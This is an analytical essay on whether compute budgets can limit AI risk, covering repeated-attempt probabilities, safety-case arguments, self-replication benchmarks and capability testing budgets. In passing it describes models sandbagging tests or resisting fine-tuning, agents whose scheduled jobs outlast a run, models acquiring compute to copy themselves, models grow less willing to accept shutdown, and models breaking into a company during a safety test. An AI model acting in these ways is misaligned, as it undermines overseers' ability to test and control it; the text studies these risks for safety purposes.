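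Ordinary use by many people adds up to far more computation than any one run, even without coordination. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting both input and output. If every run had used a full 10 million tokens, that would still have been 6 million runs. Something that happens in one run in a million would happen about six times a month at that one company.

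Users may also publish a prompt or piece of code that works, and other people's agents can then start from it. An AI company can limit each account, but a user can open another account or go to another provider. People who run an open model on their own machines choose their own limits.

### Ten thousand attempts at 0.1 percent

By the repeated-sampling formula, if each run has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent runs is

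1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 percent.

The expected number of successes is ten. An even chance of at least one takes only 693 runs.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose a tester runs a model once on each of many tasks and it succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. Several situations would produce that result, and they lead to very different outcomes when someone tries a single task repeatedly:

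| Situation | 1 run | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 0.1% chance per run | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| One task in 10 has a 1% chance per run, and the rest are impossible | 0.1% | 6.3% | 10% |
| One task in 1,000 always succeeds, and the rest are impossible | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The figures are averages over the tasks. In the last row, 10,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one attempt, because the outcome depends entirely on the task. Copies of one model have the same weights and often get the same instructions, so they tend to make the same mistakes, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. Ten thousand people who each describe a problem differently are likely to get more varied attempts than one person who submits the same prompt 10,000 times.

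Dependence between runs can also help. If every failed run leaves a note about what didn't work, later runs have a better chance. Suppose the first run has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the second 0.2 percent, the third 0.3 percent and so on. An even chance of at least one success then takes 37 runs, compared with 693 if every run had a 0.1 percent chance.

Failures can also put an end to the attempts. A company that detects a break-in may close the hole and block the attacker. If each run succeeds with probability p, and otherwise raises an alarm that ends the series with probability a (counted over all runs), the chance that a success comes first is

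p ÷ (p + a).

If each run has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding (p) and a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm (a), the attacker has about a 9 percent chance of succeeding before the alarm goes off, however many runs they can make. Someone who practises on a private copy of the software faces no such alarm. They can make 10,000 attempts on the copy, then try the one that worked against the real target. Practising this way helps less against a network whose layout the attacker can't see.

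### Computation that a token cap doesn't count

A token cap doesn't limit how much computation the agent's programs do. Evaluating a billion plans in writing would cost the $4 million calculated earlier, but if a formula can score the plans, the model can write a short search program instead. Writing 300 tokens of code costs about a tenth of a cent at Kimi K2.6's price. If the program checks 10 million plans a second, it can check every nine-step plan with ten options per step in under two minutes. Checking all twelve-step plans would take 28 hours, or less than half an hour on 64 processors.

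Handing work to a program helps with problems that the agent can describe exactly, such as routes, timetables, board games and guessing passwords. A program can't work out how a person will respond to an email without a lot of compute, so the agent still has to rely on its own judgement there. But many plans include a part that the agent can describe exactly, and it can hand that part to a program and save its tokens for the rest.

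Besides searching, an agent's programs can run simulations, train other neural networks or query a different language model, whose tokens may be billed separately. In METR's NanoGPT tests, experiments made up most of the cost, so a cap on tokens alone would have left most of the spending uncapped. A program can also outlast the run. A job that an agent schedules for midnight can start after the agent has stopped, and it might start another run.

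An operator can limit processor time, memory and the number of programs on the machine where the agent works, and can stop all the programs when the run ends. These limits don't apply to computers the agent reaches over the internet. To limit the agent's use of those computers, the operator has to restrict its network connection or the accounts and money it can use.

### Can models obtain computing resources?

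A compute budget limits an agent only as long as the agent can't add to it. RepliBench (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families from the AI Security Institute, measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights, installing the model on new machines and keeping it running there.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 families on the hardest versions of the tasks. This measure is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 6.7 percent of runs has an even chance of at least one success in ten if the runs are independent. The models could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights that had only simple protection. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would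 keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success rates on simplified tests of this kind rising from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. These figures measure what models can do when asked. The institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

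Newer hacking results are only indirect evidence here. A model that can break into a company's network might gain the use of its computers, but running a copy of a large model takes special hardware. Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI, and the chips have to read them from fast memory. Ordinary office machines have far too little of it. A system that obtained money or somebody's account key could instead buy tokens from a provider. At the hourly cost of the Zero Energy runs, $1,000 would pay for about four days of continuous work.

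### When a cap on each run limits the deployment

Some safety arguments rely on a cap on each run to limit what a whole deployment can do. For a particular task, the cap does this if all of these conditions hold:

1. The task takes more computation than one run allows, even for an unusually lucky run, and separate runs can't divide it between them.
2. A new run can't build on earlier ones, or it uses up its budget just catching up.
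3. The cap covers the programs and other models that the agent uses, and everything stops when the run ends.
4. The agent can't obtain computation from anywhere else.

When a lucky run could finish the task within the compute cap, the cap limits the whole system only if the number of attempts is also small or failures stop further attempts.

A chatbot that answers one question at a time, with no tools and no memory of earlier conversations, comes close to meeting the conditions. Its users can still copy text from one conversation to the next, so the cap limits a determined person less than it limits the model alone. A coding agent usually fails to meet the conditions because its files persist between runs, it runs programs, and it often has an internet connection. An operator can change some of this by restoring a clean copy of the files before each run, but then the agent can't do long projects,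 and those may be the reason for using it.

The company in the earlier example gives an agent $2,000 to fix 200 bugs and limits each run to $10. At the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, $10 pays for about 55 minutes. Work that takes 15.4 hours needs about 17 runs, plus whatever the agent spends on catching up. If every run starts from a clean copy with no notes, the agent can't finish the work. If the runs share a folder, the budget covers the work about eleven times over, and halving the limit on each run would roughly double the number of runs but change little else. Cutting the total to $100 would bring it below the $168 median, though GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost half that much.

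## Can a compute limit show that a system is safe?

Developers of dangerous technology often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case stays in use until the system is retired.

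*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments AI developers could make for a system's safety into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it couldn't do so given the restrictions around it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could but wouldn't, and a deference argument relies on a credible AI adviser's assurance that the system is safe. The paper compares the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber is an infant in the inability case and is in jail in the control case.

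On these definitions, a compute limit usually supports a control argument rather than an inability argument. An inability argument has to hold even if the system runs on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power, so it fails for a system that is harmless only because somebody limits its compute. Control arguments assume that the model's weights are secure, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the limit. A developer who publishes the weights therefore can't rely on a compute budget to show that the system is safe.

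### The inability argument with a budget

Clymer and colleagues build the inability argument around a red team, a group that lists strategies users or the system itself could follow to cause harm. The red team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out the strategies. The developer has to show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of how to do them), and that fine-tuning reliably reveals what the system can do. The system also has to remain incapable of the strategies for the whole deployment, and the red team has to be about as good at finding strategies as real attackers and the system itself.

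A compute budget narrows the claim. For a harm X, a budget B and some small number ε, it becomes

P(the system causes X, if it tries with budget B) ≤ ε.

The deployment is safe from X only if several other things are true:

1. The tests brought out the best that the system can do with B.
2. Neither the system nor its users can get round the cap.
3. The runs in the deployment don't add up to a much better chance than ε.
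4. The red team hasn't overlooked a cheap way of causing X.

Saved files and repeated attempts often undermine the third premise, and outside computers can undermine the second. The fourth fails for some harms however small the budget. An agent that already has access to a company's database doesn't need a long plan to delete it. The command might be ten tokens long, which costs 0.004 cents at Kimi K2.6's price. A cap can help only with harms that take a lot of work, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

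Even then, a person may do most of an attack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument for hacking. In one scenario, a technical person with no hacking expertise looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI system wouldn't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. A compute budget far too small for a whole attack might still cover the one step that the person couldn't do alone.

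### Would the tests have found the ability?

The evidence in the template comes from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker must find a hidden piece of text. One set tests whether the system can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. Evaluators compare the system's scores with those of people at each skill level. Goemans and colleagues point out that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose exercises the system does badly on. New kinds of attack are even harder to test for, so the template relies on watching for them after release and on a plan for taking the system offline.

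A low score can also mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. How hard they need to try depends on the attacker they have in mind. Simple prompts may be enough to represent a novice, while a state might use specialised tools and fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative thresholds, so that a system that does somewhat better in the real world than in testing wouldn't yet be dangerous.

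A model may also deliberately do badly in a test, which is called sandbagging. Fine-tuning can reveal some hidden abilities, but it isn't fully reliable. According to Clymer and colleagues, it might fail because there are too few examples, because the training goes wrong for technical reasons, or because the examples show a method that doesn't suit the model, even though it could do the task another way. They add that a sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training.

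If evaluators elicit a model's capabilities poorly, they will underestimate what it can do under a compute cap. Suppose an attacker's tools and prompts let the model do the same work with a fifth of the tokens the evaluators needed. Under a cap of 10 million tokens, the attacker could then do work that would have taken the evaluators 50 million. If the time horizon grows with the budget as it did on the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, the model could do tasks nearly three times as long as the evaluators would expect under that cap.

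### How small a chance can tests establish?

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance that a deployment causes a catastrophe. Suppose people make N serious attempts to misuse a system during the deployment, each with an independent chance p of success. To keep the chance that at least one succeeds below 0.1 percent, p must be below about 0.001 ÷ N.

If a system fails in all of n test runs, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3 ÷ n. Combining the two gives the number of test runs the developer would need, all of them failures:

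| Serious attempts during the deployment | Largest acceptable chance per attempt | Test runs needed | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 | $0.5 million |
| 100 | 0.001% | 300,000 | $50 million |
| 10,000 | 0.00001% | 30 million | $5 billion |

The last column uses the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Nobody will run 30 million tests of that kind, so a developer has to infer very small probabilities from other evidence.

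Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety. The evaluator tests easier versions of the dangerous task, or separate parts of it, and shows that the system fails even those. GPT-2 has such a large margin that it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer of a stronger model needs to know how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get harder.

The formulas in common use disagree about this. Take an agent with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour:

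| Length of the harmful task | Logistic curve with β = 1 | Toby Ord's constant rate of fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100 hours | 1% | about 10⁻²⁸% |

Both models of how success rates fall with task length roughly describe real agents in the range where evaluators have data. For a task a hundred times longer than the horizon, one predicts a success in every hundred attempts and the other predicts that no attempt will ever succeed. The safety argument depends on the range where evaluators don't have the data to tell which is right. Even if a dangerous task takes many more hours than the horizon, the margin may therefore be too small if thousands of people attempt the task.

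### Have models outgrown inability arguments?

Inability arguments were reasonable for the models of 2024. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that current systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any plausible setting. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a safety case for a widely available model. The case listed dangerous capabilities, or red lines, with evidence that the model hadn't reached any of them. A month later, Goemans and colleagues reported that developers relied mainly on inability, whether or not they said so.

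None of this work expected the situation to last. Clymer and colleagues judged that inability arguments would work poorly for more capable systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work could probably also make enough money on the internet to keep copies of itself running. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects future systems to pass the threshold for manipulation. It also expects control arguments to weaken once models are as capable as human experts, because a red team's best attacks may then fall short of the worst a model could do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, still lists inability among the recognised kinds of argument.

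The leading models are now too good at hacking for an inability argument to work. In a test by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which is the right condition here because Goemans and colleagues define inability as what a system can't do "even absent any safeguards". The test was easier than a real attack in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that Astra could break into any company. But it would be very hard to argue that such a model can't give a novice the skills of an apprentice.

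The position is less clear for other harms. RepliBench reported no credible threat of self-replication in 2025, but the models it tested are much weaker than current ones. The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm also still works for many small models.

Could a budget restore the argument for a strong model? Let U be the cost of the most expensive job that the operator wants done, and H the cost of the cheapest way to cause the harm. A cap B on the whole deployment is useful only if

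U ≤ B < H.

In the earlier example, a company gave an agent $2,000 to fix its software bugs. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheapest successful attack on Zero Energy cost about $50. A $40 cap would have prevented that run, but the company's agent could do very little of its work within that limit. $40 is enough for an assistant that answers short questions, so a cap could work for that kind of system if it covered everything one user can spend.

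The gap between U and H also changes over time. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 a year. If the cost of causing a harm falls as fast, an operator who starts with a tenfold margin and keeps upgrading the model will lose that margin in about 11 months. A hundredfold margin would last less than two years. An operator who keeps the same model avoids most of this loss, though better scaffolds can still lower H.

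### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made limits part of a design for advanced AI. He proposed a collection of services, each with a task of limited scope, time and resources, in place of one general agent that pursues open-ended goals. The part of his argument that concerns computation can be put like this:

1. People want AI systems for the services they provide, and those services divide into bounded tasks.
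2. Optimising a system for a bounded task, with a charge for the resources it uses, removes abilities that the task doesn't need.
3. Making plans for distant goals of its own is an ability of this kind.
4. A collection of services can therefore do everything that people want from a general agent, although no single service makes such plans.

He compares this to vehicle design, where a racing car can't carry a busload of people and a bus will never break a speed record. He says optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

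Charging for computation discourages unrelated work more effectively than capping it. Suppose most bugs cost $2 to fix and the cap on each run is $10. On a typical bug, an agent could spend another $8 on something unrelated without exceeding the cap. If training penalises every unnecessary token, even a little unrelated work lowers the agent's score. Drexler adds that the charge doesn't have to match the market price of computing. Developers could set it much higher to keep a system focused.

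The claim that optimisation removes unneeded abilities has mostly been wrong for language models. Training one general model for translation, programming and medical questions is cheaper than training a separate system for each. A model that summarises emails may therefore also be able to break into a network. A small budget can keep it from doing much with that ability in one task, but the ability remains when somebody sets a larger budget.

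Services that each have a compute limit can also combine into a system that has none. Drexler's design includes services that coordinate other services, and he accepts that some combinations might behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He proposes keeping people in charge of the larger goals. In medical research, for example, separate systems could model diseases, design experiments and compare proposals, while people oversee spending and any trials on animals or patients. The safety of this arrangement depends much more on who connects the services and chooses their goals than on how much each service can compute.

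### Will competition favour broader agents?

A company that restricts its AI to short, separate tasks may lose to one that gives an agent a whole project. Drexler replied that general agents "offer no compelling value". He argued that customers want results, such as a spacecraft design or medical treatment, and that if AI systems can develop any new service on request, a general agent with its own goals adds nothing customers would pay for.

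In a separate reply about handing over control, he argued that competition will push people to let machines decide where speed matters, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but that strategic decisions allow more time. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also give people excellent options, and a person in a hurry can choose one quickly.

These replies explain why a company might not want an agent with its own long-term goals, but not why it would keep tasks short. Splitting up a project has drawbacks. On EdgeBench, one 12-hour run did better than the best of six two-hour runs, so developers have good commercial reasons to sell the longer run. A 12-hour task still counts as bounded, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took only about three hours longer. As agents improve, a task with a definite end can still be long enough for a harmful plan.

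Drexler expected someone to build general agents unless others actively prevented it, and he saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He hoped that by the time such agents were built, powerful services would help people control them.

His later essay *The Open Agency Model* gives budgets a more modest role. Generative models propose many different plans, other models criticise them to help select one, and separate agents carry it out, each with a schedule and a budget and each accountable to someone. One reader objected that developers could set the same time and budget limits for a single general agent. That seems right. The open agency differs because the system that proposes a plan doesn't approve it or carry it out, and this separation would be useful even with generous budgets.

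### Can an old model show what the next one will do?

After OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, some people in online discussions of AI safety saw a way to look ahead. The reasoning is:

1. More inference compute can make up for less training.
2. The current model with 100 times its usual inference compute is therefore roughly as capable as the next model with the usual amount.
3. If the current model can't do something dangerous even with the extra compute, the next model won't be able to do it with the usual amount.

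The appeal is that testers would first encounter a dangerous ability in a model they already know well. They could ask the model to design something harmful without building it, and plan precautions before anyone trains the successor. The developer would also discover dangerous abilities one at a time, rather than several at once in a new model.

A hundredfold increase in inference compute makes up for about 25 to 50 times less training compute, according to exchange rates estimated from GPQA Diamond. This trade works only within a limited range. The estimates also don't account for improvements in training methods, which can make the next model much better without using more training compute.

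The results of McFadyen and colleagues are a more direct test of the idea. On tasks that both an old and a new model can solve, the new one often needs fewer tokens, so an old model with a large budget resembles a new one with a small budget. But only newer models could solve some tasks, and in mathematics, hacking and command-line work, these tended to be the harder ones. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off at budgets where most of their successors kept improving.

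The clearest warning comes from a network attack called The Last Ones, where one model's flat curve gave no indication of what Anthropic's next models would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, levelled off at a low score within a budget of 100 million tokens, and a tester would reasonably have concluded that more compute wouldn't help. Seven months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in most of its attempts with budgets of the same size. This is an imperfect test of the argument, because Mythos Preview isn't simply the next version of Sonnet.

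The largest budget in the FrontierMath experiments was only ten times the usual one, so they don't show how models that were still improving would have performed with a hundredfold increase.

Testing an old model with a huge compute budget is much better for revealing risks in the next model than for ruling them out. If the old model succeeds even once, the developer should expect the next one to succeed more often or with less compute. Newer models are usually more reliable, so a rare success can become common within a generation. But the test can easily miss very rare successes. In 100 runs, the chance of seeing at least one success is 63 percent if the old model solves the task 1 percent of the time, but only 1 percent if it solves the task 0.01 percent of the time.

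### Could the limit itself be dangerous?

The forum post *Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger* argues that such limits make AI more dangerous. Its premise is that intelligence depends on good abstractions, which compress what a mind knows about the world. Good abstractions are hard to find, so an animal or a developer that can add more capacity instead has little reason to look for them. Apes seem smarter than elephants despite having smaller brains, and the post suggests that humans became good at abstraction because walking upright limited the size of the head at birth.

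On this view, AI developers now rely on making models larger, which costs more but which nothing prevents. A hard legal limit would force them to find better abstractions, and the resulting systems might lose the odd weaknesses that still hold AI back. The post's example of a limit that could have had this effect is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

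The author calls the argument controversial and "not very well researched", and describes the part about human evolution as a just-so story. Cost can also have much of the same effect as a hard limit. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, though no law prevented it from using more. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun made training more than 20 times faster. Developers can evidently find large savings when they look for them, though they already have commercial reasons to look. A hard limit might make them look harder, but it would also leave them less compute for the experiments that lead to new ideas, so it could either speed up or slow down progress.

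*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* raises the possibility that a general AI that also behaves ethically might need more computing power than one that doesn't. A hardware limit set between the two amounts would then rule out only the safer kind. This assumes that adding ethics takes a lot of extra computing power, which it might not. The post also mentions several estimates that a good personal computer could already run a general AI. If those estimates are right, a limit would have to be very low to prevent a general AI from running.

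Both posts are about building AI systems, but a tight budget on a run can cause a similar problem, because checking work uses tokens too. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, letting agents submit further answers without feedback raised the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks they solved from roughly 53 to 66 percent, a gain of 12.7 points. An agent whose budget ran out at its first answer would have left those extra bugs unfixed. On this benchmark, agents kept a correct answer once they had one, so a user who took only the last answer would have got the same benefit.

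Suppose an agent makes a damaging mistake in 5 percent of its runs, and a final check catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. With the check, 0.5 percent of runs cause damage. If the operator lowers the compute cap so far that the agent skips the check, the rate rises to 5 percent. The lower cap might prevent an elaborate attack that was never likely, but it would also lead to ten times as many accidents.

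It is less clear whether more thinking also improves a model's intentions. When Gema and colleagues let models reason for longer, Claude Sonnet 4 became less willing to accept being switched off and o3 became slightly more willing. A tight budget also shortens the written reasoning, which gives anyone reading it less information. An operator can avoid some of these problems by giving checks a separate budget, so that the agent can't save tokens by skipping them.

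### What a budget adds to other safeguards

A compute cap is more useful as one of several arguments in a safety case than as the only one. Clymer and colleagues allow for arguments that are too weak alone but together show that the risk is acceptable. They also suggest that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", so that regulators hear both sides. For a compute budget, those experts would have the unusually concrete job of finding the method of causing the harm that needs the least compute.

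An enforced cap makes a system easier to evaluate. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, so evaluators can't tell from those results what the models would do with a billion. If the whole deployment is limited to 50 million tokens, they don't need to know, but they still have to allow for attackers who use the tokens better than they did.

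Budgets also limit the number of attempts. Suppose access controls and the model's refusals reduce an attacker's chance of success to 0.1 percent per run. With 10,000 independent runs, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. If the account is limited to $2,000 and each run costs $168, the attacker can afford only 11 full runs and has about a 1 percent chance of success. Keeping the chance that low requires both safeguards, and the attacker must be unable to open more accounts.

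A budget that has to be renewed gives people regular chances to review the work. Suppose reviewers have a 20 percent chance, at each review, of noticing an attack that takes 15 hours. If the agent needs approval every five hours, the attack has a 51 percent chance of passing all three reviews. With hourly approval, it has about a 4 percent chance of passing all fifteen. The benefit would be smaller if the reviewers kept missing the same thing or began to approve requests without reading them.

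Renewals are most informative when the operator knows what a job usually costs. If an agent asks for $50 to fix a kind of bug that normally costs $2, the bug may just be hard, but the operator has a reason to read what the agent has been doing before paying for more.

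## At what budget should dangerous capabilities be tested?

Customers choose their own compute budgets, so most models have no cap on the whole deployment, and evaluators have to decide when to stop a test. AISI emphasises that if a model is still improving at that point, its score is a lower bound on what it can do. People who see only the score may mistake it for the model's limit and release the model with too few safeguards.

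Testing every task at the largest budget anyone might use would cost far too much. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that a hacking test run capped at 50 million tokens costs around $10 on average. At that price, five runs on each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. If an attacker could spend $10 million on a single target, matching that budget in every run would cost $3.55 billion per model.

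Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time to study a model before its release. Longer tests can also be risky. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a safety test.

### The case for measuring the whole curve

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that single scores hide both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. He proposed plotting performance against compute, and revising benchmarks and companies' safety frameworks to allow for "realistic high-compute use".

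In an essay from the same year, Brown pointed out that a state could spend over $10 million on one task. He also raised the problem of agents that work on a task for longer than the gap between model releases. At 100 tokens a second, an agent would take 116 days to write a billion tokens. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a test that long on the older model would have finished after its successor came out.

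A single agent can't spend $10 million quickly, so a state in a hurry would have to run thousands at once. A test with one long run can't show how well those agents would work together.

### Is a larger budget a new model?

Brown's essay also discusses a dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting that improves the model's performance on complex problems at inference time. According to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 percent on the ARC puzzles, while a preview of Deep Think scored 45.1 percent at 100 times the cost. That is an average gain of 7 points per tenfold increase in spending.

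Google had published a separate document, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), for the previous version. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, which announced the Gemini 3 version, said that safety testers would get access before subscribers did. Early in 2026, Google released an upgrade with much higher benchmark scores. Nathan Calvin, who works at the AI policy group Encode, publicly asked whether he had missed its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. He complained that companies that publish nothing avoid the scrutiny that more open companies receive.

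According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its first statement. It then said that the upgrade's extra capability didn't make it subject to the requirements of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, and that it had done further safety testing and would share the results shortly.

If evaluators had measured Gemini 3 Pro's capabilities across a range of inference budgets up to Deep Think's, a mode that only uses more inference would need little new testing. If they had tested at only one ordinary budget, they would have to treat that mode much like a new model. An upgrade that also changes the model's training needs new tests in either case.

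The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published after the dispute, sets two conditions for reassessing a later version of a model. The model must have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and Google must believe that this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google judges the first condition by factors such as the model's size, origins and benchmark scores. The framework doesn't list inference compute among them, though a mode like Deep Think would raise the scores. The second condition depends on Google's judgement, so the company could take the same position again.

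### Testing until the curve flattens

Testers could keep raising the budget until the score levels off, for example until a tenfold increase in tokens adds less than 1 point. METR points out in a review of capability measures that this rule gives no answer if the score never levels off. Scores in AISI's capture-the-flag tests were still rising at 50 million tokens.

The token budget at which scores stop improving also depends on how the test is run. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 levelled off before 5 million tokens when it got no feedback, but it was still improving at 5 million when it was told which of its answers were wrong.

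An agent may also stop before it reaches a high token cap. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, every HealthBench run without feedback ended before using the 10 million tokens allowed, because the agent kept repeating its answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used all 10 million. Evaluators could describe both sets of runs as tests at 10 million tokens, so they should also publish how many tokens the runs used.

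An average score that barely rises with the token budget can hide an important result. On a set of 100 tasks, a slope of 1 point means that the model solves about one more task with ten times the tokens, and that task may be the dangerous one.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach (the share of tasks it solves at least twice) has stopped rising. The aim is to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that ran out of tokens. Suppose a test produced these results:

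| Tokens per run | Reach | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20% | 12% |
| 10 million | 45% | 28% |
| 50 million | 60% | 41% |
| 100 million | 60% | 47% |

The minimum informative budget would be at most 50 million tokens, because the model solves no additional tasks at 100 million. Its average score still rises because it becomes more reliable on tasks it could already do. A budget of 50 million would be enough to find out which tasks the model can do, but not how often it succeeds.

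This method can miss tasks that a model solves only occasionally. If a model solves a task in 10 percent of its runs, five runs have only an 8 percent chance of including at least two successes, so the task would usually not count towards the model's reach. If the task is dangerous, a 10 percent success rate could be enough to cause harm. Evaluators also need results from a larger budget to know that a smaller one was sufficient. They therefore save money only if those results carry over to other tasks or models, but newer models have often kept improving at budgets where older ones levelled off.

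### Testing at an attacker's budget

Evaluators can choose a compute budget to match the people they are worried about. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators justify their test conditions by referring to the attacker or use they have in mind. Tests with high budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while tests with low budgets show how accessible a capability is to everyone else.

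The cost of this rule depends almost entirely on the attacker. For 20 tasks with five runs each, the totals might be as follows:

| Attacker | Budget per task | Cost of 100 test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $20 | $2,000 |
| Criminal group | $10,000 | $1 million |
| State | $10 million | $1 billion |

The first two budgets are guesses, and the third is Brown's figure. A large developer can afford to test at the budgets of individuals and criminal groups, but not at the budget of a state unless the evaluators limit the testing to a few runs or tasks.

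A budget chosen today will also become outdated. If the cost of a dangerous capability fell by a factor of 13 a year, as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score does, one that costs $10 million now would cost under $5,000 in three years. A developer that accepts a risk because only states can afford the attack should therefore expect criminal groups to be able to afford it within a few years.

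Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March results, proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a short run costs $0.50 and succeeds 1 percent of the time, a medium run costs $4 and succeeds 20 percent, and a long run costs $30 and succeeds 30 percent. A success then costs $50 with short runs, $20 with medium ones and $100 with long ones. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success on difficult tasks also falls and then rises as runs get longer.

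AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget that captures a model's abilities without overspending. That budget is a good estimate of what a thrifty attacker would spend. But the model may succeed more often, and on harder tasks, at much larger budgets, and an attacker who cares about one particular target might pay for those.

### Projecting from cheaper runs

Evaluators who can't afford to test at the relevant budget can measure success rates at smaller budgets and extrapolate. AISI is developing methods for this. In its March results, success rates rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

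The March post says that a model with 5 percent success at 2 million tokens "might reach 30%" at 50 million. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement, but they are convenient for seeing how a projection works. The slope is

(30 − 5) ÷ log₁₀(50 ÷ 2) = 25 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 18 points per tenfold increase.

At 500 million tokens, the line therefore predicts 30 + 18 = 48 percent.

A straight line can't hold at every budget. This one predicts negative success rates below about 1 million tokens and more than 100 percent above about 400 billion. Other assumptions fit the same two figures equally well:

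| Assumption about the curve | 500 million tokens | 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48% | 66% |
| S-shaped (logistic) curve | 66% | 90% |
| Half the slope above 50 million | 39% | 48% |
| Flat above 50 million | 30% | 30% |

The flat case is realistic, given the plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found on ordinary benchmarks.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, offers a reason why the slope might change. During training, a model practises on tasks with a limited amount of compute each. Let N be the compute per task below which 99 percent of the training compute was spent. Early reasoning models such as o1 probably gained little from more compute than they had practised with. Some recent models keep improving beyond it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He describes how well they do so with two numbers:

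- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising.
- The slope is the fraction of the expected gain that the model achieves beyond N.

If f is the curve fitted to results below N and p is the slope, the score at a larger budget x is

f(N) + p × (f(x) − f(N)).

Setting N to 50 million tokens and p to 0.5 gives the third row of the table. But outsiders don't know N, because developers don't publish how much compute their models used on each task in training. An outside evaluator could measure a steady rise in performance up to 50 million tokens without knowing that the model had never practised with a larger budget. Tillman thinks compute extrapolation makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities, and expects both numbers to improve.

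A projection can also be far too low if success on a task appears suddenly as the budget grows. No model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who tested at 2 million and 20 million tokens would have recorded no completions, and a linear projection from those results would have predicted none at any larger budget. They could have made a better projection by counting how many steps each run completed, since partial progress can rise long before the first full success.

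Chance adds more uncertainty. If the 5 and 30 percent came from 100 independent runs, the projected 48 percent would have a margin of about plus or minus 15 points, even if the straight line were correct. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show that success rises with the budget, but too small to estimate the rates precisely.

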